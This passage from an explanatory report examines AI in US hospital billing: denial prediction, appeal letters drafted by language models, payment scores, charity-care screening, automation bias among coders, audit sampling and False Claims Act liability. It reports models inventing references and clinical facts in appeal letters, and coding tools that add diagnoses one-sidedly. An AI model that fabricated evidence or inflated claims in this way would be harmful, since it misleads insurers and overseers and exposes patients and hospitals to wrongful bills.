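All of these could reduce denials, so a hospital that judges the software by its denial rate would count each as a success. Suppose 100 patients had acute heart failure, the diagnosis adds $4,000 to each payment, and the plan rejects it for 60 of them. The hospital appeals all 60 at $100 each and wins 40. It is then paid for the diagnosis in 80 patients, which brings in an extra $314,000 after the cost of the appeals. If it stops coding the diagnosis, it has no denials to contest but loses the $314,000. The next version of the model would then learn from undisputed claims for chronic heart failure, with nothing in them to show that the patients' condition had been acute.

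This makes reported drops in denials hard to interpret. *AI in Revenue Cycle Management (RCM) and Medical Claims Processing* (Petrov and Khuntia, 2025) reports that a pilot at Kaiser Permanente reduced initial denials by 17 percent within six months, mainly by finding eligibility mismatches and missing documents. The paper gives no comparison group and doesn't report whether staff also dropped claims they could have defended.

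Staff also can't tell from a prediction alone which change would help. In *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that predict a denial, look up insurers' policies and recalculate the risk after possible changes. They trained and tested the system on invented claims. For one $8,909 claim, it estimated the risk of denial at 79.8 percent. It calculated that obtaining prior authorization would raise the risk to 94.3 percent, which makes no sense as advice. It also calculated that faster processing would lower the risk to 7.2 percent, but difficult claims may take longer to process, and the program that generated the data had linked processing times to denial rates. The hospital also can't know the processing time before it submits the claim.

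The billing company Ensemble used a language model to sort more than 60,000 denial letters into nearly 600 recurring reasons, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What 80M transactions reveal about payment delays and denials*. Ensemble found, for example, that insurers use different definitions of sepsis. A hospital can use this information to send each insurer evidence that meets its definition. But it could also start diagnosing sepsis differently depending on the patient's insurer. The company's account gives no figures on either practice.

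Other products work on claims that insurers have already denied. The vendor-sponsored AHA report describes Ailevate's software, which proposes corrected codes for resubmission, but gives no success rate.

### How AI drafts an appeal

To draft an appeal, the software finds the insurer's reason in the denial letter. It then retrieves the relevant policy and searches the medical record for evidence on each point. For Helen, it would need the plan's definition of acute heart failure, the X-ray report and the record of her intravenous drugs. A language model turns these into a letter, which a nurse or doctor should check against the medical record.

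The letter can contain errors even if every step appears to work. The software may retrieve an outdated policy, or the model may write that Helen's oxygen level fell to 86 percent when nobody recorded that reading, or cite a study that doesn't exist. The hospital can lose a valid appeal if the insurer notices the error, and the insurer may pay for something the record doesn't support if it misses it.

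McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026) tested appeal letters in *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-GuidED Procedures*. Four models wrote letters about one simulated patient, and four radiologists assessed them without knowing which model had written which. The radiologists flagged false content in 16 of 48 assessments. The three models that the researchers call offline fabricated 80 percent of their references, and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 29 percent. The radiologists thought that 71 percent of the letters would need less than 10 minutes of editing, which may be too little time to check every reference and clinical fact. The radiologists agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict, so their scores are weak evidence of the letters' quality.

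A newer model did much better on a related task. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write approval requests for 29 invented kidney patients. Only one letter contained a false statement, a reference to an irrelevant drug trial. The researchers counted 27 of the 29 letters as having valid references, although they describe citation faults in three. Six letters had wrong diagnosis codes, mostly because the model chose a more advanced stage of kidney disease than the test results supported. An insurer that checked only the references would miss the coding errors.

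The best current models rarely invent citations, at least in law. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, found that Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited from memory, and Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of 6,157. Two small models produced most of the nonexistent laws cited in the test. Hospitals that run AI on their own computers to protect patient data, as AHA's report recommends, may choose a smaller model, which could invent more citations.

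A real citation can still fail to support the argument. Campos and colleagues report that 214 of their system's 216 policy citations were valid, but they checked only that each passage existed and that the system had retrieved it. The citations in their $8,909 example would pass this check, even though the claim was for outpatient care covered by one fictional insurer and the system cited rules on inpatient care from three others. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools retrieved real documents but still gave false or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries.

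No independent study appears to have measured whether AI-written appeals succeed more often than human-written ones. The letters may make little difference in some cases, as *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) notes that some reviewers barely consider them. Vendors nevertheless encourage hospitals to appeal more, and SmarterDx's *How hospitals are using clinical AI to appeal 100% of clinical denials* (2025) is an advertisement for contesting every denial, which would include correct ones.

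### Chatbots that answer billing questions

Patients can ask a billing chatbot what a charge means, how much they owe or whether they can pay in instalments. If a patient asks about a hospital bill while her health plan is still reviewing an appeal, the chatbot might read the current balance and tell her to pay it. It could also repeat an incorrect cost estimate, or offer a payment plan to someone who qualifies for free care. The patient bears the cost of each mistake, at least until someone corrects it.

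The evidence on these chatbots is very limited. Petrov and Khuntia say the chatbots make bills easier to understand, and that health systems using AI payment platforms collected 15 to 20 percent more from patients. But they don't report how often the chatbots' answers were right, and the higher collections could include money from people who should have received help.

The closest measured comparison to billing chatbots is AI-drafted replies to patients' medical questions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that staff in real clinics nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. When a chatbot replies directly to patients, no one edits its answers first. Patients who don't speak English well may find it hardest to spot a wrong answer, but no published study appears to compare the accuracy of billing chatbots across languages.

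### Scores that predict who will pay

A hospital can use a prediction of whether a patient will pay to decide how often to contact the patient, whether to offer instalments and when to send the debt to a collector. One Indiana health system defines its payment score as the probability of collecting at least $50 within 12 months, according to the Lown Institute's *Can AI help reduce medical debt?*.

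These scores can harm patients when hospitals treat a patient's likelihood of paying as a measure of their ability to pay. *Improving FAP Presumptive Eligibility in the Age of Un(der)insurance* (2025), from Undue Medical Debt, a charity that cancels medical debts, distinguishes between the two. The table shows what can happen if a hospital relies on the payment score alone.

| | Score predicts payment | Score predicts no payment |
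|---|---|---|
| **Patient can afford the bill** | The hospital sends a bill and the patient pays | The hospital may write off money it could have collected |
| **Patient cannot afford the bill** | The patient may pay by going without food or further care | The hospital may send a collector instead of offering help |

The Lown Institute describes a hypothetical single mother who earns $35,000 a year and has a short hospital stay. Most non-profit hospitals would probably treat her free of charge. But because she has a good credit score and has always paid her bills, software could mark her as likely to pay, and the hospital could pursue her for the full amount.

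*Predicting a Need for Financial Assistance in Emergency Department Care* (Davis, Nourazari and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model can end up measuring payment instead of need. The study used bills for 1,055,941 emergency patients from 2015 to 2017. Despite the title, its models predicted whether patients would pay within 90 days. A wealthy patient who forgot the bill would therefore count as needing help, while a patient who borrowed money to pay would not.

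Only 39 percent of the patients paid in time, so predicting nonpayment for everyone would have been right 61 percent of the time. The most accurate model was right 72.4 percent of the time. A decision tree correctly identified 87 percent of the patients who did not pay in time, but because its accuracy was at most 72.4 percent, it must also have wrongly predicted nonpayment for at least half of those who did. A hospital that used the predictions to offer help would make some unnecessary offers, but one that used them to refuse instalments would hurt patients who would have paid.

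Insurance was the strongest predictor of whether patients paid. Only 12 percent of uninsured patients did, compared with 48 percent of other patients. Age also predicted payment, with rates of 25 percent among people aged 25 to 34 and 51 percent among those aged 55 to 64. A hospital that gives low-scoring patients stricter terms would therefore put more pressure on uninsured and younger people.

Petrov and Khuntia argue that models trained on past payments may also overestimate the risk of nonpayment among low-income and minority patients, but they don't measure the effect. Davis and colleagues did not include race, income or language in their model and had no postcodes, so their results can't show whether the model treated those groups unequally.

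### Screening for financial assistance

US non-profit hospitals must have a policy on free or discounted care, but many eligible patients never apply. Screening software looks for them by estimating household income from credit records and local data. Grady Health in Georgia screens every patient this way at registration and automatically gives the discount to those who meet the income limits, according to the Lown Institute.

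The software's estimate of a family's income can be wrong because it depends on old or incomplete information. Suppose a hospital gives free care to families of four with incomes below $65,000. The software estimates a family's income at $70,000, but one parent has just lost a job. The family gets the full bill unless it knows to apply anyway. If the software underestimates a family's income, the hospital bears the cost of any discount it gives by mistake.

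Undue Medical Debt concedes that no tool on the market estimates income perfectly, but gives no error rates. It suggests that hospitals accept a patient's own statement of income when documents are hard to get, especially for people who are homeless or face language barriers. It also warns that a score predicting how likely a patient is to pay should never override an income estimate that suggests the patient qualifies for financial assistance.

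The timing of charity care screening matters as much as its accuracy. Many hospitals screen insured patients only after a bill is overdue, by which time the patient may have had several calls about it, skipped follow-up care or paid with a credit card. Late screening still helps the hospital, which can record the unpaid bill as charity care instead of bad debt. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals use algorithms to transform bad debt into charity care* pointed out years ago that the practice may benefit hospitals more than patients.

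HFMA's *More hospitals adopt tech-driven screenings for charity care eligibility* (2025) reports that automatic screening for charity care is spreading, but it relies on Undue Medical Debt's own conversations with hospitals. No published audit appears to show how many eligible patients the tools miss, or whether they miss more people in some racial or language groups.

### Patients' own AI tools

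Patients can now use AI to contest a denial themselves. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* describes tools from Sheer Health and the non-profit Counterforce Health that analyse denial letters, compare them with the patient's policy and draft appeals. Another company, Claimable, charges $50 per case and covers 90 treatments. It says that about three in four of its users get their denials reversed, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

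Claimable's figure has no comparison group. In Medicare Advantage, about four in five appeals already succeed, while in other kinds of insurance patients often lose. Claimable also chooses which treatments it handles appeals for, and may choose those with the strongest cases.

Patients could benefit even if the success rate falls, provided the tools lead more of them to appeal. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients with denials used to appeal and 5 won. If AI raises the number of appeals to 100 and 40 succeed, the success rate falls from 50 to 40 percent, but 35 more patients get their treatment or their money. The other 60 have spent time and perhaps a fee on an appeal that failed. Carmel Shachar, who directs a health law clinic at Harvard, warns that laypeople may struggle to tell when the AI has made something up. Patients can check a letter's account of their symptoms, but will find it much harder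 to check whether a cited study supports the treatment.

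## Checks that hospitals can run on their own tools

A patient who contests a bill can get only that bill corrected. The hospital has every chart and can see what its software suggested, so it can catch errors before a claim goes out and look for the same error in other claims.

### Testing on the hospital's own records

Before staff rely on a coding tool, the hospital can test it on old charts without billing from the results. The old claims are a poor standard for judging the tool, because it could score well by repeating the hospital's past mistakes. Experienced coders should instead set the standard by coding the test charts again, without seeing the old codes or the tool's.

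A vendor's results from another hospital may not carry over, because hospitals write their records differently. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100,656 discharge summaries from one Taiwanese hospital and tested it at a second without retraining. More than half of the first hospital's summaries had all five sections that its coders used most. The second hospital's summaries included operation notes and pathology reports much less often. The model performed consistently at both hospitals, but it might not at another.

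Hospitals also need to separate their results by type of care. *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* compared software with manual coding to find out which specialties the software suited. A hospital could use such a comparison to decide where to use a tool, for example in cataract surgery but not in intensive care.

Most US hospitals say they do some testing. The table uses 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues for hospitals with predictive AI.

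| Check | At least some models | All or most models | Hospital did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The survey covered clinical and administrative models together, so a hospital could answer yes without testing its billing software. It also did not measure how thorough the tests were. In the 2023 survey, hospitals were less likely to evaluate billing models than clinical ones, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). The share of these hospitals using predictive AI for billing then rose by 25 percentage points in a year. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept AI questions in its latest survey, so newer figures may follow.

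In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, according to HIT Consultant (2026). It covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, safety monitoring, and transparency and training. None of these areas is specific to billing.

### Quoted evidence for each code

A hospital can require its software to attach a passage from the chart to every code. The system built by Motzfeldt and colleagues already works from such passages. A coder checking the code for Helen Marsh's acute heart failure would then immediately see the doctor's entry from the second day.

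Quotations make checking faster, but they can make a wrong code look convincing. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), a study of explanations in diagnosis coding, warns that they can lead to too much trust. For example, a hurried coder might accept the genuine quotation "Chest X-ray shows no pneumonia" as support for a pneumonia code.

The software also needs to be able to abstain, which means making no decision and passing the case to a person with the reason. If it must always choose a code, it will choose one even when the record has too little information to support any.

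### The decision-basis contract

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026), by a German university team, describes a system that checks codes already on a claim. It is the most detailed recent design for checks that hospitals can run on their own tools. The "contract" in the title is a fixed set of rules for what the system may conclude.

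An ordinary program does the first part. It finds the edition of the fee catalogue in force on the treatment date and checks that each billed code is in it. It then adds up the quantities, compares them with the maximum allowed, and looks for pairs of codes that cannot be billed together.

A language model then checks billed items against the documentation one at a time. For each item, it receives the catalogue's description of the service and a list of details the documentation must contain. It can answer that the documentation supports the item, contradicts it or lacks a required detail. For the first two answers it must supply a quotation, and the program searches the documentation for those exact words. If they aren't there, the program discards the answer and marks the item as undecided.

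The program combines the findings in a fixed order, and the first row that applies decides the whole claim.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| A broken rule or a contradicted item | Not supported |
| A missing rule or an undecided item | Cannot be evaluated |
| A missing detail in the documentation | Insufficient documentation |
| None of these | Supported |

The test set has 36 short cases in German with 83 billed items. Claude Fable 5 drafted the cases, and two of the researchers edited them together. The cases use an invented catalogue of 14 codes, modelled on a German fee schedule, with a 2024 and a 2025 edition. Three blood draws exceed the 2024 limit but not the 2025 one, so the program must pick the right edition. Only 9 of the 36 claims should be approved.

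Hölter and colleagues ran four freely available models on their own computers. For comparison, they gave each model the whole case, the full catalogue and the rules in a single request, with no program checking the result.

| Model | Correct with the contract | Correct with a single request | Wrongly approved with the contract | Wrongly approved with a single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 28 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 0 | 0 |
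| MedGemma (27B) | 22 of 36 | 19 of 36 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 33 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 28 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 111 of 144 | 118 of 144 | 6 | 16 |

With the contract, the models reached the right result slightly less often but wrongly approved far fewer claims. Nearly all of that reduction came from MedGemma. The other three models together made one wrongful approval with the contract and two without it. A hospital with a good model might therefore gain little safety from the contract and send more sound claims to its staff.

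The quotation rule accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Across two versions of the contract, with and without the lists of required details, the program discarded 21 answers for lack of a valid quotation, and 19 of them had been right. In one case, the documentation expressly stated that the doctor had not examined the patient. Gemma correctly found that this contradicted the bill but supplied no quotation, so the result was "cannot be evaluated" instead of "not supported".

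The fixed rules prevented some careless approvals. One claim listed the code "I1", which is not in the catalogue. In the single-request version, the larger Qwen model's response stated that no rule existed for this code but still approved the claim. Under the contract, the program blocked it.

The lists of required details helped all four models. Fourteen items had a missing detail, so the models had 56 chances in total to spot one. They did so 44 times with the lists and 29 times without them. A hospital could write such lists for its most disputed codes without adopting the rest of the design.

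These results come from one run per model on very short cases, and the team did not test whether the system helps human reviewers. US hospital stays involve much longer records and many more codes. Hölter and colleagues also note that their program checks only whether a quotation is present, not whether it is relevant, so a single matching letter would pass.

### Why a human approver may catch little

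Hospitals usually rely on a coder or doctor to catch the software's errors. Turning off automatic acceptance makes that person act on each suggestion, but they can still do so without reading the chart.

According to Cleveland Clinic's *AI tools boost efficiency patient experience*, the clinic's coders typically review more than 100 documents per case, which can take up to an hour. At an hour per case, a coder finishes eight cases in an eight-hour day. If managers expect 24 because the software has already proposed the codes, the coder has 20 minutes for each and must leave much of the chart unread.

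Three trials show what happens when coders work with suggestions:

- Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, analysed 300 notes coded by 15 health workers. With the tool, the median time for longer notes fell by 46 percent. Accuracy rose from 62 to 67 percent on longer notes and from 60 to 70 percent on shorter ones, but both gains could be due to chance.
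- Dai, Li and colleagues ran a 13-week trial with ten certified coders at the first Taiwanese hospital. The coders worked faster and were about as accurate as before.
- *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* reports an older test with eight coders. Their median F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.92, with no saving in time. The best unaided coder slipped from 0.98 to 0.95.

Suggestions therefore seem to help the average coder, or at least do no harm, but average accuracy does not show how often coders catch a wrong suggestion. In the Scandinavian trial, about a third of the coding still disagreed with the answer key after a person had approved it. However, the key came mainly from one senior coder.

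Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount contrary information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 percent when the suggestion was correct to 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

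Coders might do better, since they can look for words in a chart instead of interpreting an image. The experiment's suggestions also came from a simulated product that was wrong unusually often. But research cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found that over-reliance grows as advice becomes harder to verify, and advice is hard to check against a chart with 100 documents.

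*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology specialists, found that AI improved their performance overall. It also found a 7 percent rate of automation bias, defined as wrong AI advice overturning a specialist's correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to worsen the effect on performance.

Human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions were harder to find because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

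According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. A hospital can change at least the last two. It could ask coders to choose the main diagnosis before they see the software's choice. It could also plant wrong suggestions, count how many the coders catch, and remove the rest before billing. Suppose coders catch 30 of 50. If they catch real errors at the same rate and the software is wrong on 10 percent of charts, about 4 percent of claims still go out wrong.

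### Clinical validation before billing

A coder cannot decide whether Helen had acute heart failure, even after reading the whole chart. If the evidence looks weak, the coder or a documentation specialist sends the doctor a question, called a query. Software now writes many of these queries.

The main professional guidance on queries is ACDIS/AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026). The final version, from August 2026, holds queries from software to the same standard as those from people. ACDIS is the association for staff who review clinical documentation. Close to 200 individuals and groups commented on the draft, according to Hendren's *Note from the ACDIS Director* (2026).

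Under this standard, a query must cite facts from the chart and say where they appear, without interpreting them. It may give a heart rate of 120 but may not call it tachycardia. It must not mention payment, and its title must not suggest an answer, so "respiratory status" is acceptable but "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" is not. The doctor must be free to give a different explanation. If the doctor rejects the software's suggestion, staff may not ask again just to get another answer unless new clinical facts have emerged.

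A doctor who confirms a diagnosis in response to a clinical validation query should also give the evidence for it. Helen's doctor might choose between "ruled out", "present, with the following evidence" and "other". If the doctor chose the second, they would add the X-ray findings and Helen's response to the drugs, which would help if her insurer later challenged the claim.

ACDIS and AHIMA say that any message presenting a doctor with a specific diagnosis to consider for a specific visit is a query, whatever the vendor calls it. A diagnosis that a scribe adds to a draft note would arguably count too. The associations warn hospitals not to assume that a vendor's tool follows the rules. Hospitals that let software send queries without prior human review should audit those queries regularly.

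The guidance is not law, and a biased tool could comply with it. It allows a query to offer a single diagnosis plus "other", which makes the diagnosis the easy choice. The associations acknowledge that software may favour payment over accuracy, but the audits they recommend to address this focus on each query's wording, evidence and answer options. A tool could therefore pass even if it generated queries only about missing diagnoses and never about doubtful ones.

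Managers who set query-rate targets can add to the pressure on documentation specialists to pass on weak suggestions from the software. ACP Hospitalist's *Do documentation improvement queries help* (2022) criticises programmes that judge specialists by an arbitrary query rate, such as 35 percent.

### How many charts an audit needs

A hospital can check a random sample of claims after submitting them. The sample size depends on whether the hospital wants to detect a problem or measure how large it is.

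Suppose 5 percent of charts contain a coding error. The chance that a random chart is correct is 0.95, so the chance of finding at least one error in *n* charts is:

**1 − 0.95ⁿ**

If 5 percent of charts were wrong, a random sample of 59 would contain at least one error just over 95 percent of the time. A hospital that finds no errors in such a sample can therefore be fairly confident that the true error rate is below about 5 percent. The sample is too small to rule out rarer problems. If 1 percent of charts were wrong, it would contain an error only about 45 percent of the time.

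Measuring the error rate takes many more charts. If the hospital expects a rate *p* of about 10 percent and wants a 95 percent margin of error *m* of 3 percentage points, it needs:

**n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m² = 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 385**

A coder who spends an hour on each chart needs about a week and a half to review 59 charts and nearly ten weeks to review 385. A small hospital could reasonably run the smaller check every few months and the larger one only when the smaller one finds errors.

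Auditors are also prone to automation bias, so they should code each chart before they see the billed codes. A second person should settle any disagreements. The sample must come from all charts, not just those where the software added something, or the audit will miss diagnoses that the software overlooked.

Auditors also need to record whether each error raised or lowered the bill. Suppose an audit of 400 charts before a hospital starts using a tool finds 20 bills that are too high and 20 that are too low. A second audit of 400 charts afterwards finds 20 too high and 4 too low. The error rate has fallen from 10 to 6 percent, but overbilled charts now outnumber underbilled ones by five to one.

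The hospital can make this comparison properly only if it takes the first sample before switching the tool on, or saves enough old charts to sample later. The same reviewers should check both sets in mixed order, without knowing which set each chart came from. Measuring a change takes more charts than measuring a single rate with the same precision. Two samples of 385 charts would estimate the change to within about 4 percentage points, and getting within 3 would take about 770 charts in each sample.

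The overall error rate can also be low when the rate for one group of patients is high. Suppose the software makes errors in 5 percent of charts for English speakers and 25 percent for everyone else, who make up a tenth of patients. The overall rate is 7 percent. A sample of 385 would include only about 38 patients from the smaller group, enough to estimate their error rate to within about 14 percentage points. To compare groups by language, race, age or insurer, the hospital needs to sample extra charts from the smaller groups.

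### Comparing the recording with the signed note

When an ambient scribe has drafted the note, the hospital also needs to check it against the visit. In a policy brief on scribes, Dai and colleagues recommend randomly auditing signed notes against the audio to catch those that have gradually filled up with unnecessary or unsupported material.

A reviewer would listen to the recording of the visit and mark each statement that supports the bill as present, absent or different. This would catch errors that a chart audit misses, such as a note that still lists the blood thinner Helen had stopped taking. If the hospital also kept the scribe's first draft, the reviewer could see whether the software made the mistake or the doctor added it later. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that little research has compared real drafts with the final notes.

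Some true statements will be missing from the recording because a surgeon may examine a hip in silence or read old scans before the patient arrives. The reviewer should check missing statements against other records, such as the log of when the surgeon opened the images, before calling them false.

One pilot shows that checking a few hundred notes is practical. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes how 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and rated 356 of them for accidental inclusions, omissions, invented content and bias. They scored each error by how much it could harm the patient. A billing audit would need a different scale, because an invented phone call to a cardiologist might not harm the patient but could still raise the billing level of the visit.

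The main obstacle is that the recording may not exist. Some scribes may never store it, as GAO warns, and others delete it within weeks, often before an insurer has questioned the claim. But keeping every recording for years would put patients' privacy at risk.

A hospital could instead pick visits at random soon after they happen and keep only those recordings, with the patients' consent, until reviewers have finished. Doctors should not know in advance which visits will be in the sample. Listening to 385 visits of 15 minutes each would take about 96 hours, plus the time to compare the notes.

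### Correcting claims and paying vendors

When an audit finds an error, the hospital should correct the claim, whether it was paid too much or too little. If it was paid too much, it has to repay the insurer, and for Medicare the law requires this. A patient who paid a share of the inflated price is owed a refund too. Staff should also correct the medical record, or a false diagnosis may turn up again in the scribe's next draft.

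An error in one chart may be repeated in many others. If an auditor finds that a template turned "history of stroke" into a new stroke, the hospital should search for every claim that used the template. It can do this only if it has logged the software version, the suggested code, the quoted evidence and the person who accepted the code. ACDIS and AHIMA also want a faulty query from software to trigger the same corrective process as one from a person.

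A hospital's contract with its vendor can support or undermine these checks. Dai and colleagues advise buyers to judge scribes by clinical and operational results, not by higher visit levels or more recorded diagnoses. They also recommend clawbacks, which let the hospital recover money from the vendor if insurers cut payments and cancel out the gains. Clawbacks protect the hospital's budget, but they depend on how insurers react, not on whether the codes were right.

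A vendor paid a share of added revenue earns more when its tool produces higher codes, and this incentive is hard to correct with a penalty for errors. Suppose a tool adds $1 million in billing and the vendor receives 20 percent, or $200,000. If an audit finds that a tenth of the additions were unsupported, the hospital repays insurers $100,000, while the vendor returns only its $20,000 share and keeps $180,000. A flat fee per visit or per clinician removes the direct payment for higher codes.

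The contract should also give the hospital access to recordings, drafts and logs for its audits, and require the vendor to give notice before changing the model. Without notice, the vendor could replace the version the hospital tested, and the hospital would not know to repeat the test.

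## Law, outside audits and changes to payment

When an internal audit shows that software has inflated a hospital's Medicare claims, the hospital must repay the overpayment by a deadline. If managers ignore the finding, an honest error can become a violation of the False Claims Act.

### Who answers for a wrong claim

The law treats AI as a tool, so the people and organisations that use it are responsible for the resulting claims. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly presents a false claim, or causes someone else to present one, owes the government three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim, which inflation adjustments had raised to between $14,308 and $28,619 by 2025. The Act also covers claims sent to a contractor that spends government money, which can include a Medicare Advantage plan such as Helen Marsh's. It does not cover bills to purely private insurers, which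 have to rely on their contracts and state law.

"Knowingly" here covers a hospital that knows a claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. But innocent mistakes and ordinary negligence are not enough, according to a 1999 appeals court ruling quoted by Alexi, a legal research company. According to the law firm Hall Render (2025), the Supreme Court has since held unanimously that the test is what the defendant actually knew or believed. So a hospital whose staff thought the claims were wrong can't escape liability by finding a favourable reading of the coding rules afterwards.

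With autonomous coding, a hospital may submit a false claim that nobody there has looked at or knows is false. The case would then probably depend on whether the hospital showed reckless disregard, which has no precise definition and is judged on the facts of each case, according to a legal digest from the National Academies Press. A court might ask whether the hospital tested the software, sampled its claims and followed up complaints. The government could cite research such as that of Motzfeldt and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that no existing approach was ready to replace human coders. A hospital could respond with good test results for a newer tool. No court appears to have decided how much checking of AI-coded claims is enough.

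### When a hospital ignores its own audit

Suppose a hospital's software added a major complicating diagnosis to 1,000 pneumonia claims that went to traditional Medicare. Internal auditors check a random 100 of the charts and find that 12 do not support the diagnosis. Those 12 patients had no other complicating diagnosis, so Medicare overpaid $4,632 for each. On March 1 the auditors report that about 120 of the 1,000 claims are probably wrong, for a total overpayment of about $556,000, but the finance director files the report and leaves the software on.

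Even if the hospital sent the original claims in good faith, it must now repay the overpayment. eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments*, the current federal rule, generally gives it 60 days from when it identified the overpayment. The hospital can pause this deadline while it investigates in good faith whether the same fault affected other claims. The pause ends when the investigation ends or 180 days after the hospital identified the first overpayment, whichever comes first. The hospital then has whatever remains of its 60 days, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

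A hospital that starts investigating at once therefore has up to about 240 days. If it waits 30 days, it has used half of its 60 days, and the deadline falls around day 210. In a similar example from CMS, reprinted by Morgan Lewis (2024), one badly documented claim gives a practice reason to suspect that the same doctor's other claims are wrong too. The duty covers overpayments received in the previous six years, so the hospital should also check earlier claims if it was already using the software then.

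In this example nobody investigates, and the 60 days run out on April 30. Keeping the money after that can violate the False Claims Act. The hospital knew about the 12 claims. Its auditors had also predicted about 108 more wrong claims, and choosing not to look for them could count as deliberate ignorance, even if the hospital argues that it did not know which ones they were.

If the hospital leaves the software on after March 1, it does so knowing about the fault. The government could then also argue that new claims containing unsupported diagnoses added by the software were knowingly false from the start.

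If a court found the hospital liable for all 120 original claims, the hospital would owe three times the loss, or $1,667,520, plus at least $1,716,960 in penalties at the 2025 rates. The total, about $3.4 million, is six times what repayment would have cost. A court can reduce the multiple from three to two if the hospital reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully and comes forward before any government action begins.

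The repayment rule could give a hospital a reason not to audit at all. Until 2025, an overpayment counted as identified if the hospital should have found it through reasonable diligence. The rule now uses the False Claims Act's standard of knowledge. The law firm Holtzman Vogel warns in *CMS's Revised Medicare Overpayment Rule* that providers must still investigate credible signs of error and maintain internal audits. A hospital that ignored complaints about its software would risk liability, but it is less clear whether the same is true of a hospital that received no warning because it did not audit.

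### When the vendor is liable

A vendor can be liable for causing a hospital to send a false claim. The government would have to show that the vendor knew its product was producing false claims, or recklessly ignored the possibility. A bug that the vendor fixed promptly probably wouldn't meet that standard. An internal message proposing to accept weaker evidence for diagnoses that bring higher payments would be far stronger evidence against the vendor.

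The Justice Department has already accused one coding company, DxID, of searching old medical records for diagnoses and submitting ones that the records did not support. DxID, a subsidiary of the insurer Independent Health, earned a share of the added payments, as some AI vendors might. In December 2024 Independent Health agreed to pay up to $98 million, and DxID's former chief executive agreed to pay $2 million. The settlement included no finding of liability.

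States can also sue over software that doesn't work. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Sues United Healthcare and Optum* (2026) announces a lawsuit over a Medicaid computer system that allegedly crashed on its first day and never worked properly. The case is only a loose precedent for AI coding because it concerns a failed product, not inflated codes.

### Recent enforcement cases

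The best-known recent cases involve insurers' own coding, and the central allegations concern the actions of people rather than AI. In March 2026, Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over diagnoses it had reported for Medicare Advantage members. According to the Justice Department's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, Aetna paid coders to review members' charts for the 2015 payment year. It allegedly submitted the extra diagnoses they found but did not withdraw earlier ones that the charts did not support.

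The government did not allege that Aetna used AI, but software that looks only for missing diagnoses would correct errors in the same one-sided way. A company that saw unsupported diagnoses and kept the money for them could face the same accusation.

Aetna also allegedly reported morbid obesity for members whose recorded body mass index did not fit the diagnosis. A few lines of ordinary code could have caught many of those errors. A former Aetna coding auditor brought that part of the case as a whistleblower and will receive $2,012,500. The auditor in the hospital example could sue on the government's behalf in the same way. Aetna's settlement also included no finding of liability.

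Arnold & Porter's *Aetna Pays $117.7 Million as Government Intensifies Medicare Advantage Scrutiny* (2026) describes the case as part of a continuing federal effort. That effort also produced a record $556 million settlement with Kaiser Permanente in January, according to Becker's *Aetna to pay $118M to resolve Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*.

Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare in May 2026 over a plan for older people on MassHealth, the state's Medicaid programme. MassHealth pays the insurer monthly for each member. For members living at home in eastern Massachusetts in 2025, it paid $1,306 at the lowest of three levels of need and $4,265 at the highest. The insurer's nurses assess the members, and MassHealth's computer sets the level from their answers.

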